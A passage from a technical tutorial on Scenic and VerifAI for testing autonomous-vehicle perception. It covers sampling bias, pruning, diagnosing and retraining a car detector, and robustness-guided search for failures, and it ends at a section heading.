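Let p be 0.5, and let B be true in 20 per cent of draws. Suppose first that Scenic tosses the coin once for each scene it delivers and keeps the result until a draw passes. It then enforces B in half of the scenes, and all of those satisfy B. Another 20 per cent of the remaining half satisfy B by chance. The share of delivered scenes that satisfy B is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 per cent.

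Now suppose that Scenic tosses the coin again at every attempt. Out of 1,000 attempts, it enforces B in 500, and the 100 that satisfy B pass. It ignores B in the other 500, so all of them pass, and 100 of these happen to satisfy B. That makes 200 scenes out of 600, or 33 per cent, which is below the specified 50. The share is too low because, whenever Scenic rejects a scene for violating B, it tosses the coin again for the next attempt and may then ignore B.

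If B is true in a fraction q of draws, one toss per scene makes it true in a fraction p + (1 − p)q of the generated scenes, which is never less than p. One toss per attempt makes that fraction q / (1 − p + pq), which is less than p whenever q is below p / (1 + p). If an author wants at least 90 per cent of images to show a car driving on the right, tossing per attempt falls short of that unless at least about 47 per cent of draws already show one.

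According to Scenic's documentation, the tool randomly decides once per scene which requirements to enforce "for this sample", then draws the random values. After a rejection, it redraws the values but keeps the same requirements. The example therefore gives 60 per cent. In the version 2 edition of Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the procedure also begins with this decision.

The formal semantics that Fremont and colleagues published does not match this. It puts the coin toss inside each run of the program, then discards the runs that fail and renormalises. Taken literally, these rules give a probability of 33 per cent, although the paper states that its definition "clearly ensures" at least p. The documented procedure does ensure at least p, but a programmer who built a new sampler from the paper's rules would get a different distribution for the same program.

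Even the documented procedure can produce too few scenes that satisfy B if B is rare. By default, Scenic's `generate` function raises an error after 2,000 failed attempts. If B is true in one draw in 10,000, Scenic finds a scene within the limit only 18 per cent of the time when it enforces B, but succeeds at once when it ignores B. A script that catches the error and calls `generate` again starts with a new coin toss, so only about 15 per cent of the scenes it collects will satisfy B. The `generateBatch` function has no limit by default, so it avoids this bias but takes a long time.

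### Runs that depend on the tested system

With moving agents, D is a distribution over pairs of starting scenes and policies. The simulator's physics turns each pair into trajectories, so nobody can work out the distribution of trajectories from the code alone. Fremont and colleagues note that, for sampling, the program contains an unknown function.

Temporal requirements make this more serious, because Scenic discards runs that break them. One of the paper's examples is `require eventually ego in intersection`. If the ego car is the system under test, whether a run counts depends on how well that system drives. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 simulations the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there and the car stops short of the junction, and that in 45 others the car reaches the junction and hits something. Scenic discards the first 100, so the measured failure rate is 45 in 900, or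 5 per cent, even though the car misbehaved in 145 of the 1,000 runs, or 14.5 per cent.

This program would also test two versions of the detector on different sets of situations, which makes their scores hard to compare. To avoid both problems, a programmer can restrict the program's requirements to the other agents and the starting scene, and put whatever the tested car has to do into the system property.

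### Pruning

Rejection sampling spends time on scenes that cannot meet the program's requirements. As the last step of compiling a program, Scenic therefore prunes the sample space, removing parts that are certain to break a requirement. Pruning must be sound, meaning that it never removes a scene that could have passed, and it must preserve the relative probabilities of the remaining scenes. D then stays the same and only α rises. Fremont and colleagues describe four pruning methods.

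If an object must lie wholly on the road, its centre must be at least as far from the road's edge as it is from the nearest point on the object's outline. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that distance is 0.9 metres. Scenic shrinks the road by this margin and draws the centre from what is left, which avoids about a quarter of the draws on a straight road 7 metres wide. Shrinking the road rules out no valid positions, because a car centred in the removed strip would stick out over the edge at any angle.

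The orientation method applies when two objects follow the direction of the road, a requirement limits the angle between them, and they can be at most a distance M apart. For example, one of the paper's programs places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead and requires it to face roughly towards the camera. Scenic divides the road into polygons with a constant direction of traffic. In each polygon, it keeps only the points within M of a polygon whose direction can satisfy the limit on the angle. In the example, this removes the middle of a large one-way system, because no oncoming lane is close enough. No valid scene is lost, because the second car in a valid scene is always in such a polygon, at most M away.

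*Size.* Three lanes of traffic side by side need a minimum width. If a road polygon is narrower than that, at least one car must be in another polygon. Scenic therefore keeps only the points of the narrow polygon that are within distance M of another polygon. This removes any narrow street that is far from other roads but keeps the end of a narrow street near a junction.

*Reachability.* An agent that has to reach a region within time T and cannot go faster than S must start within a distance S × T of that region, so Scenic can remove starting positions farther away. For example, a car that has to run a red light within 10 seconds at no more than 15 metres per second must start within 150 metres of the intersection. If the car also has to stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road and remove more positions. If the simulator lets cars go faster than S, Scenic will remove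 starting positions from which the agent could have arrived in time.

Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of 3 or more. In their experiments, "all reasonable scenarios" needed at most several hundred attempts, and Scenic produced a scene within a few seconds. The researchers wrote these scenarios themselves, mostly with a handful of cars, so the figures are weak evidence of how Scenic would perform on a crowded junction with many interacting constraints.

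### When rejection sampling fails

Scenic needs 1/α attempts per scene on average, where α is the acceptance probability. This probability can become very small when a program places many objects independently. With twelve objects that each satisfy their own requirements half the time, α is about 1 in 4,096, and most calls to `generate` will reach the limit of 2,000 attempts before they find a scene. Sampling takes even longer when each attempt requires a simulation. If one run takes 30 seconds and one in a hundred meets a temporal requirement, each accepted run takes 50 minutes on average.

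If the requirements contradict each other, α is zero and Scenic will never find a valid scene. For example, an author might ask for a visible car more than 50 metres away in a world model where the camera's range is only 30 metres. Scenic reports the same error for this program as for one whose valid scenes are rare. The author can raise the limit on attempts, but she learns more by removing requirements one at a time until scenes appear.

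Often the best remedy is to rewrite the program so that it places objects correctly from the start. `new Car on visible road` needs far fewer attempts than placing a car anywhere and then requiring it to be visible. As the junction example showed, though, such a rewrite can change the distribution, so the programmer should compare samples from the old and new programs.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods might also help. They start from a valid scene and make small random changes to it, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that reproduces D in the long run. They therefore don't have to find each valid scene from scratch. However, successive scenes resemble each other, and the usual statistical bounds assume independent scenes. Fremont and colleagues mention these methods only as future work, and the current documentation still describes rejection sampling.

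Scenic can let an external sampler, usually one from VerifAI, choose the values of individual parameters. VerifAI offers random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly. It also offers cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation, which use the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Scenic's source code shows that the external sampler receives a feedback value after a rejected scene, so it can learn to avoid values that break the requirements.

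Scenes from these samplers generally do not follow a distribution that the author wrote down. The author can give a parameter a starting distribution, but Scenic's documentation warns that VerifAI may only approximate it. Cross-entropy sampling then shifts the distribution towards values that cause failures. This helps find failures, but the share of failures among these scenes is not the failure rate under D.

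### Checks to run

All of these effects show up in samples. Sampling takes little compute because Scenic can generate static scenes without rendering them, so an engineer can inspect a thousand scenes before rendering any images.

She can start by plotting the marginals, where a marginal is the distribution of one parameter with all the others ignored. VerifAI's `pointForScene` function converts a scene into a point in the feature space, which she can then plot. A histogram of street types would show the 25 per cent. With 1,000 scenes, an estimate of that size is accurate to about 3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 50 per cent. She should also plot important parameters against each other, because a histogram of one parameter cannot show a diagonal relationship between two. If she then deletes the `require` statements and plots again, she can see how much of the difference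 comes from the author's own requirements and how much from the built-in ones.

The rejection rate is easy to log, because Scenic's `generate` function returns the number of attempts along with each scene. However, the overall rate is a poor measure of how much rejection changes the distribution. In the street example, Scenic rejects 40 per cent of draws and halves the share of narrow streets, while a program that rejects 99 per cent of draws on every kind of street leaves the mix unchanged. It is better to fix one condition at a time and compare the average number of attempts. In the street example, the average is 1.1 for wide streets and 3.3 for narrow ones, and this difference shifts the frequencies. These counts miss some of the effect, because they exclude scenes that Scenic pruned during compilation. Each built-in check also has its own message, such as "Containment violation" with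 the name of the object, so an engineer can count which requirement causes the most rejections.

She should also check the script that calls the program, because it may use `conditionOn`, which fixes an object or parameter at a chosen value for all later scenes. Scenic's documentation warns that this function changes the distribution and does not check whether the new one is equivalent to the old one. A reviewer who has only the scenario program will not know that the script used it.

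Finally, someone has to look at individual scenes, both as images and as numbers. Scenic can write out a sampled scene as a short program with concrete values, although this leaves out the agents' behaviours. Images reveal errors in the map that no plot of the parameters will show. For their study with Grand Theft Auto V, Fremont and colleagues had to reconstruct the road network from an overhead picture of the game's map. The reconstruction was imperfect, so some scenes had cars on pavements or central reservations, and the researchers removed those images by hand. Such filtering acts as an extra requirement and can shift frequencies like any other. Because the program contains no trace of it, the engineer should record how many images she removed and why.

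## Testing, debugging and retraining an image detector

Once sampled scenes look right, an engineer can render them as single images and score a detector on them, without having to control a vehicle. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2019 with SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in real time, using Grand Theft Auto V to render the images. Their extended 2020 paper includes the same results. SqueezeDet is now an old network, so its percentages are unlikely to match those of current detectors, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar methods to newer networks.

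The researchers began with four general programs, for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. The programs specified little except that every car faces within 10 degrees of the direction of the road. The researchers used 1,000 images from each program for training (4,000 in total) and another 50 from each for testing (200 in total). The network trained on the 4,000 images is called the generic detector below.

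The researchers scored the detector on each image by comparing its predicted boxes with the true boxes. A predicted box is correct if its overlap with a true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that the detector finds. Both figures are averages over the images in a test set.

### Testing by condition

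Fremont and colleagues tested the generic detector in good and bad conditions by fixing two global parameters, time and weather, in the general programs. One version specified noon and sunny weather, and the other specified midnight and rain. Precision was 83.1 per cent on the generic test set, 85.7 per cent on bright days and 72.8 per cent on rainy nights.

Recall hardly changed, at 92.6, 94.3 and 92.8 per cent. The detector still found most of the cars on rainy nights, but it also drew many more boxes that matched no car. These figures work out to roughly 16 false boxes per 100 cars on bright days and 35 on rainy nights. The counts are approximate because the researchers averaged precision over images. A vehicle using this detector would be more likely to brake unnecessarily than to miss a car.

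The detector does worse on rainy nights, but the test changes darkness and rain together, so either could be responsible. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default weather distribution makes rain less likely than sunshine. But dark, wet images may also be harder for any detector, however many it has seen. Retraining with more rainy nights would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers went on to a different rare case.

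Engineers can test newer networks in the same way. *Lumos* (2025) uses Scenic and the CARLA simulator to test vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In one test, the program puts a barrier across the car's path, in either rain or clear weather, and the model should answer "no" when asked whether a building blocks the route.

A condition can also be a continuous quantity, such as distance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates the probability that a version of the YOLOv11 network detects a car in each 5-metre band of distance. The estimates come from 181,000 camera images, collected by driving a simulated car towards a red Toyota Prius 500 times in CARLA, starting about 210 metres away. They are more useful to the designer of a braking system than a single average, because the car needs to detect the obstacle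 while it can still stop. However, they apply only to one model of car in one colour, and successive images from the same run are too similar to count as independent tests.

### Training on a rare case

Fremont and colleagues next looked at images in which one car partly hides another. In Scenic 3 syntax, a program equivalent to theirs is:

```
tilt = Range(-10, 10) deg
shift = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
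ego = new Car with roadDeviation tilt
nearCar = new Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
new Car beyond nearCar by (shift, Range(4, 10)),
    with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
```

The last statement puts a car 4 to 10 metres behind `nearCar`, as seen from the camera, and shifts it to one side so that part of it stays visible. The property `roadDeviation` is the car's angle to the direction of the road.

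Fremont and colleagues took their ordinary images from Driving in the Matrix, an existing data set of screenshots taken at intervals while the game's own AI drove around in Grand Theft Auto V. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced 250 of them (5 per cent) with images from the occlusion program and trained it again. They repeated this eight times with different random selections of images, and tested on 200 images of each kind. The table gives the average and spread over the eight runs, in per cent.

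| Test | Trained on 5,000 ordinary images | Trained on 4,750 ordinary images and 250 occlusions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary images, recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Occlusions, precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Occlusions, recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on occlusions rose by 6.1 points. Performance on ordinary images stayed the same, but it was low, as the detector missed almost two thirds of the cars in those images.

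If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain in precision is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gain in recall is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for average precision, which summarises precision over all confidence thresholds. On occlusions it rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2, a difference of more than four standard errors.

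The detector may have improved partly because retraining added images made in the same way as the test images. The 250 new images come from a Scenic program, as the occlusion test set does, and they all show exactly two cars, so they differ from the screenshots in more than occlusion.

Fremont and colleagues ran a second experiment that largely rules this out. The training set had 1,000 images, and the ordinary ones also came from a Scenic program, which places two cars anywhere in view. With no images from the occlusion program, the detector found 82.1 per cent of the cars in the occlusion test. Recall rose to 86.9 per cent when images from that program made up a tenth of the training set, to 89.7 per cent at a fifth and to 90.1 per cent at three tenths, so most of the benefit came from the first 200 images. The spread over eight runs was less than 2 points for each mixture, and results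 on ordinary two-car images did not get worse.

A few occlusion images helped in both experiments. With the screenshots, the detector mainly drew fewer wrong boxes, whereas with the two-car images it mainly missed fewer cars. An engineer who repeats the procedure can expect some improvement on the rare case but can't tell in advance which kind of error will become less common.

### Tracing one failure to its causes

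Debugging can also start from a single failure. Fremont and colleagues chose an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the generic detector reported three cars, giving a precision of 33.3 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. To find the cause, they wrote separate programs that each varied a few features, and generated 150 images from each program. If precision rises when a feature varies, the feature's original value contributed to the failure, whereas if precision stays low, the failure does not depend much on that feature.

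| What the program varied | Precision (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3 |
| Background | 50.5 |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8 |
| Position, but always close to the camera | 53.1 |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9 |
| Position and angle | 67.5 |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3 |
| Position, always close and with the same apparent angle | 52.4 |
| Position and car model, always close | 58.6 |

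Fremont and colleagues wrote more programs after seeing the results of the first three. Changing the car's model and colour had helped most, and changing the background least. Varying the model and colour as well as the background raised precision from 50.5 to 61.3 per cent. Varying the angle as well as the position raised it from 58.9 to 67.5 per cent, while keeping the car close to the camera lowered it from 58.9 to 52.4 per cent. They concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the angle of view all contributed to the false boxes, but that the model mattered little once the car was close.

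The last two conclusions, that closeness matters and that the model matters little among close cars, rest on small differences of 6.5 and 5.5 points respectively. Precision on a one-car image mostly lies between a third and one, so the standard error of a difference between two averages of 150 images can be nearly 4 points. Chance could therefore account for a good part of both differences. The programs also varied model and colour together, so the results cannot separate the effect of the car's shape from that of its colour.

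The effect of the car model depends on the rest of the scene. In the original scene, changing the model and colour raised precision from 33.3 to 80.3 per cent, but among close cars in various positions, changing the model raised it only from 53.1 to 58.6 per cent. Statisticians call this an interaction. Varying one factor at a time from a fixed starting point cannot reveal interactions, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains with the example of a sensor's detection distance. Detecting them requires testing combinations of factors, because a factor may have an effect only when combined with another.

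Such a design would be practical for the false triple detection. There are four features (model, background, closeness and angle), each either fixed or free, so there are 16 possible programs. At 150 images per program, the design would take 2,400 images, compared with 1,350 for the nine programs in the table.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes designs of this kind for any image generator with separate controls. For each factor, the method compares how much the network's loss varies between the factor's values with how much it varies among images that share a value. The ratio, F, is large if the factor affects the loss. In one experiment, Sarkar trained a network to outline objects in 500 simple artificial scenes in which only the objects' material varied. On a balanced set of test scenes, F was 89.8 for background complexity, which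 was fixed in the training scenes, but only 1.5 for material.

To save images, Sarkar suggests rendering only a selection of the combinations. With five factors of two values each, as few as eight images can compare the two values of every factor. But a design that small cannot distinguish the effects of some factors from interactions between other factors, and a network's errors are too irregular for eight images to establish much. Sarkar's experiments used balanced sets of 400 and 5,000 images and analysed each factor separately, so they did not test for interactions either.

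Many engineers still vary one factor at a time, because the results are easy to read. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) starts from a cloudless scene in CARLA with a stop sign ahead. One set of images shows the sign hidden to four degrees while the distance and weather stay the same. The results show how quickly a detector gets worse as more of the sign is hidden, but they cover only good weather.

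### Retraining on the cause

After investigating the false triple detection, Fremont and colleagues wrote a program describing any car close to the camera. They didn't specify the car's model because it seemed to matter little at short range. A second, narrower program also required a shallow view angle. They then replaced 400 of the 1,000 one-car images in the generic training set with images from one program or the other, and retrained the detector.

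For comparison, they also tried ordinary image augmentation, which makes new training images by altering old ones. They cropped, flipped and blurred the original failing image to make 400 versions of it. On a generic test set, now enlarged to 400 images, the results were as follows:

| Replacement images | Precision (per cent) | Recall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Altered copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
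| Close cars | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

Retraining on images of close cars worked best. For every 100 cars, the retrained detector drew about six fewer false boxes and missed about one more car. Whether this makes a vehicle safer depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the system property has to determine.

The narrower program helped less, although it was closer to the original failure. Fremont and colleagues think the detector may have overfitted to the limited range of angles. They explain the harm from the altered copies in the same way, since 400 versions of one picture contain very little variety. The copies are therefore a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would have altered many different images, as augmentation normally does.

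The researchers report one figure for each training set, with no measure of spread. In the occlusion experiment, precision varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, so a single gain of 4.5 points is encouraging but not conclusive. Researchers later followed the same steps of finding failures, diagnosing them and retraining with TaxiNet, an aircraft navigation network that they tested in a closed loop.

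### Learning rules from many failures

Writing nine programs by hand to explain one image takes time. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated the diagnosis. They ran SqueezeDet on images from a Scenic program and labelled each image correct or incorrect. They used standard algorithms to find rules that predict the label from the semantic parameters. For example, a rule might be that the detector fails when the other car is nearer than a certain distance. Adding this rule to the program as a further condition gives a narrower program, and the detector should fail on most of its scenes.

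Two algorithms produced the rules. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes by one parameter at a time until each group contains mostly successes or mostly failures. The conditions along a branch form a rule. The anchors method starts from one scene and looks for a short set of conditions under which nearly all scenes get the same label. It has to try many scenes, and rendering them all would take too long, so Kim and colleagues trained a fast statistical model to predict whether the detector would succeed.

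They tested the method on four traffic situations, with 950 images for learning the rules and another 950 for testing them. To check the rules for failure, they also generated 500 new images from each narrowed program. The best results were:

| Situation | Failures in the original program (per cent) | Failures after adding the best rule (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| A car intruding over a traffic island | 34.7 | 87.2 |
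| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7 | 44.9 |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3 | 83.4 |
| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4 | 57.3 |

In the traffic-island situation, the best rule for failure was that the other car was within 8.84 metres and of one particular model. The best rule for success only limited the car's map coordinate, which at that location put it more than about 11 metres away. With this rule, the share of images with correct detections rose from 65.3 to 89.4 per cent. Both rules agree with Fremont and colleagues' finding that SqueezeDet has trouble with close cars. This is only modest evidence of a general weakness, because both groups used the same type of network and the same game.

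The rule for the four-car situation is much harder to interpret. It specifies the models of three cars and limits the colours of two of them. The detector failed on 57.3 per cent of the 500 new images, which shows that the rule was not an accident of the data. Without this check, an engineer would have had little reason to believe the rule, because very few of the 950 images can have supported it. If the program picks each of the three models independently from the 14 available, only one image in 2,744 has the right combination.

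The rules also miss most failures. When Kim and colleagues used them to predict which test images the detector would fail on, recall was very low and in some cases zero. Each rule identifies a small group of scenes in which failures are common, so avoiding those scenes or fixing the failures in them leaves most other failures in place.

The definition of failure also affects the results. Kim and colleagues counted an image as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. With one car in the image, a single false box lowers the score to 0.67, which counts as a failure. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 0.86. This may partly explain why the four-car situation had the fewest failures, and it means a detector could miss the car cutting in and still pass.

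The method can only find causes that the program records. In the junction situation, the game added pedestrians that the Scenic program had not specified, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The researchers could not remove these pedestrians or include them in the rules, and they suspect this is why the anchors method did worse than the decision trees there. They also fixed the camera's position and direction in each program, so the rules may not apply elsewhere on the map.

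Kim and colleagues tried to improve the rules by searching the network for patterns of active neurons that often accompany a correct or an incorrect result. They used these patterns to sort the images into finer groups before learning the rules. This gave the best rule for success in all four situations but generally made the rules for failure worse. The patterns they found for failure covered at most 27.6 per cent of the failing images.

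### Adding failures to the training set

An engineer can also skip the diagnosis and train directly on the failures. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop that tests the detector on generated images and keeps those the detector gets wrong. Once the loop has collected enough failures, it adds them to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the detector.

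The experiments used the SqueezeDet detector, but not Scenic or Grand Theft Auto V. A simple generator pasted pictures of one to three cars onto one of 35 road backgrounds, scaled them to fit the perspective, and adjusted qualities such as brightness and contrast. Fourteen numbers described each image. After training on 1,500 random images, the detector reached 98.5 per cent precision and 98.4 per cent recall on 750 others.

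The researchers then collected 1,500 failures with each of several sampling methods. They added half of each collection to the training set and kept the other half for testing. On a mixed test set of failures, the original detector had a precision of 64.1 per cent. Cropping, flipping and blurring half of the training images raised this to 69.9 per cent. Adding failures found by uniform random sampling raised it to 77.0 per cent, and adding failures from the evenly spaced Halton sequence raised it to 79.8 per cent.

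These gains exaggerate how much the detector improved because the test sets contain only images that the original detector got wrong. Almost any other detector would do better on them, including one trained on the same images from a different random start. The large improvement also applies to only about one image in a hundred, since uniform sampling in a separate run produced 103 failures in 10,000 attempts.

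The comparison also lacks a training set with 750 new random images in place of the 750 failures, so we cannot tell whether any new scenes would have improved the detector as much. Sarkar's experiments include such a control, and random images helped more than targeted ones. A network that classified simple shapes had seen only a few orientations in training and had learned to use position as a clue to shape. Images chosen to correct these two faults raised its accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 per cent, while the same number of random images from the full, balanced range raised it to 82.4 per cent.

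Sarkar treats the random images as an ideal reference rather than a competing method. But someone writing a scenario program can usually sample broad random scenes as easily as targeted ones, so they should try the random scenes first. Targeting probably matters more when there are many parameters and failures are rare, because random images then contain few of the cases that the detector needs to learn.

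Dreossi and colleagues also repeated their loop. The first round of collecting failures took 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They took this growing difficulty as an informal sign that the detector had become more reliable. Precision on ordinary test images stayed above 98 per cent throughout, but new failures still appeared. After two rounds, the best detector had a precision of only 53.1 per cent on the third collection of failures. After the third round, the detector that did best on the third collection had fallen from 86.5 to 83.8 per cent precision on the first. An engineer should therefore keep the old failures and test on them again after each round.

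To speed up the search, the researchers recorded the features of each failure in an error table and looked for recurring combinations, such as a white car driving away on a forest road, which appeared 13 times in 500 failures. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the generator produces the same combination in images that the detector gets right. Still, when the researchers sampled only from the car models, backgrounds and other values they had identified using the table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts instead of 103. Training on 250 of these images worked about as well as training on 750 failures from uniform sampling.

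For numerical features, Dreossi and colleagues calculated the direction in which the failures vary most. They interpret the result in two opposite ways. They first explain that a feature with a large value in this direction makes no difference to the failure, but they later conclude from large values for position and brightness that the detector is sensitive to both. The first interpretation makes more sense, because failures spread over the whole range of a feature suggest that the detector fails whatever the feature's value.

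VerifAI includes both the loop and the error tables. According to Dreossi and colleagues, samplers that ignore earlier results are better for collecting varied failures, while samplers that use those results quickly find many similar ones. Near-duplicates add little to a training set, and two failing scenes might differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) therefore measures the variety of the failures as well as their number.

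### Test images from the same renderer

In all the SqueezeDet experiments, the training and test images came from the same renderer, including the Driving in the Matrix images, which are screenshots from Grand Theft Auto V. Dreossi and colleagues used a single source deliberately, so that differences in image style could not affect their comparisons. But every car in the generic training and test sets has one of the same 13 shapes, so a detector could improve its score by learning those shapes without getting better at recognising cars in general. The experiments also leave open whether retraining helps on real roads. Finding out would require testing on real data, as *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) does for detectors trained in CARLA.

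Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used artificial images only for diagnosis and real ones for retraining. They trained three other detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet, to find vehicles in aerial photographs. They made the artificial images with Imagen 3, a learned model that generates images from text, instead of a scenario program and a renderer. They produced 5,453 images with 304 combinations of features such as scene type, season and weather, and compared the detectors' scores for each feature.

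The detectors often did badly on urban and industrial scenes, both in simulation and in real photographs. Panev and colleagues then collected about 2,000 real images for each of three types of scene (urban, industrial and desert) and added images of the weak types to the training data. Average precision rose by up to 13 per cent, although the added images amounted to less than a tenth of the original training sets. This took far fewer images than adding untargeted real ones. The result is better evidence for targeted data than the SqueezeDet experiments provide, and it suggests the opposite of Sarkar's result with simple shapes.

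The learned generator made the diagnosis less certain. Imagen 3's images did not always match the instructions, so Panev and colleagues used another model to check which features each image showed. A generator may also change one feature when instructed to change another. Sarkar simulated this with a generator whose drawing style also altered the objects' size. The analysis then attributed more of the network's errors to style and fewer to size.

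The generated images also came without labels. Panev and colleagues had several models propose boxes around the vehicles, and people accepted or rejected each box. They cite estimates of about 1 second to check a box and 26 seconds to draw one by hand. With a scenario program, the positions of the vehicles are already known.

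## Searching for failures in a closed loop

Tests on single images count missed cars and false detections, but they do not show which errors would cause an accident. A detector that misses a car in one image may find it in the next, while there is still time to brake. Small errors can also add up. If a network estimates in every image that an aircraft is slightly farther left than it really is, the controller will keep steering it to the right. Engineers therefore search for failures with the whole system running in a closed loop.

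Dreossi and colleagues used the robotics simulator Webots to test a vehicle approaching a road blocked by a disabled car and some traffic cones. A neural network based on SqueezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and the vehicle starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The property being tested requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot the new lane. The search varied the position and angle of every object, the colour of the disabled car, and the vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. In one scene it found, the disabled car was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of that car. The vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed into the disabled car, a consequence that a test on still images would not have shown.

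### The search cycle

VerifAI, the toolkit behind this search, repeats five steps for every run:

1. A sampler picks a value for each semantic parameter.
2. VerifAI sends the values to the simulator, which runs the system and returns a trajectory, a record of how the scene developed.
3. A monitor calculates a score from the trajectory. A score below a chosen threshold counts as a violation.
4. VerifAI passes the score back to the sampler, which may use it to choose the next values.
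5. VerifAI records the run in an error table, with one row per run and one column per parameter.

The monitor can be a temporal logic formula or an ordinary Python function. The error table is for diagnosis. The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* is set to save only the runs that violated the property, but the successful runs are worth saving too, so that the engineer can compare them with the failures.

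### Scoring a run

A verdict of "passed" gives a search little guidance because it does not show how close the system came to failing. VerifAI therefore calculates a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the property with some margin and negative when the run violates it.

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along a runway, provides a simple case. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested whether it always stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If d(t) is the aircraft's distance from the centreline at time t, in metres, the robustness value is

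ρ = min over all t of (1.5 − d(t)).

A run in which the aircraft drifts up to 2.1 metres away scores −0.6. A run with a peak drift of 1.4 metres scores 0.1 and passes, but a slightly different scene might fail.

The same approach works for more complicated formulas. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. In many of the TaxiNet tests, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. Under the first property, a start at 8 metres scores −6.5 or worse however well the system steers. The researchers therefore required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres at some point in the first 10 seconds and to stay there until the end of the run:

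ρ = max over t ≤ 10 of [ min over t′ ≥ t of (1.5 − d(t′)) ].

The inner minimum covers fewer moments as the starting point t gets later, so it can't decrease, and the maximum always occurs at t = 10. The formula therefore reduces to the minimum of 1.5 − d(t′) from the tenth second onwards, and nothing before then affects the score.

Because the score depends only on the worst moment, an aircraft that is 2.1 metres off for one second gets the same score, −0.6, as one that is 2.1 metres off for 20 seconds. *ScenicRules*, the 2026 driving benchmark, can score the distance to other vehicles either by the worst moment, which favours trajectories without any extreme violation, or by the sum of all violations, which penalises a car that is often slightly too close.

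A score can also stop changing where a search most needs guidance. For example, if the score measures how much of a car's area is off the road, it stays the same once the whole car has left the road, whether the car is 1 metre or 50 metres away. *ScenicRules* solves this by adding the squared distance to the road.

Combining conditions in different units creates another problem. If a property limits both deviation and speed, "and" compares metres with kilometres per hour. Exceeding the speed limit by 5 km/h then scores −5, which hides the −2 for a dangerous deviation of 2 metres beyond the limit. The engineer should rescale the conditions first, for example by dividing each by the largest violation she would tolerate.

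### Choosing the next scene

Random and Halton sampling ignore the scores and are called passive, while cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation use them and are called active.

| Sampler | How it chooses the next scene | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws from the program's distribution | Measuring how often the system fails | Slow to find rare failures |
| Halton | Takes the next point in a fixed, evenly spread sequence | Covering a few parameters with few runs | Keeps testing regions where nothing fails |
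| Cross-entropy | Draws from a distribution that shifts towards earlier failures | Collecting many similar failures | Can settle on the first failure it finds |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model of the score and picks a promising point | Slow simulations with few parameters | Hard to fit when there are many parameters |

Cross-entropy sampling divides the range of each parameter into intervals called buckets and gives each bucket a probability. Suppose there are five buckets for the time of day, each starting at 20 per cent. After each failure, the sampler might reduce all five probabilities by a tenth and add the total removed to the bucket in which the failure occurred. One failure in the late afternoon raises that bucket's probability to 28 per cent, and ten in a row raise it to 72 per cent, so the sampler then draws most of its scenes from the late afternoon.

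This method works best when one range of each parameter causes the failures. It works less well when failures depend on particular combinations of parameter values, because it learns a separate distribution for each parameter. For example, if a system fails only on cloudy mornings and clear afternoons, the sampler would find equal numbers of failures in the morning and afternoon, and equal numbers under cloudy and clear skies. It would then draw the time and the weather independently, so half of its scenes would be clear mornings or cloudy afternoons, when the system doesn't fail.

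The two active methods also use different amounts of information. In Scenic's interface to VerifAI, a positive score leaves the cross-entropy sampler unchanged, so a near miss has no more effect than a perfect run. The sampler has to find its first failure by chance. Bayesian optimisation can use near misses, because its model predicts the score itself. If scores fall from 1.2 to 0.3 as the start moves towards one end of the runway, the method will try scenes further in that direction.

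### Search methods inside a Scenic program

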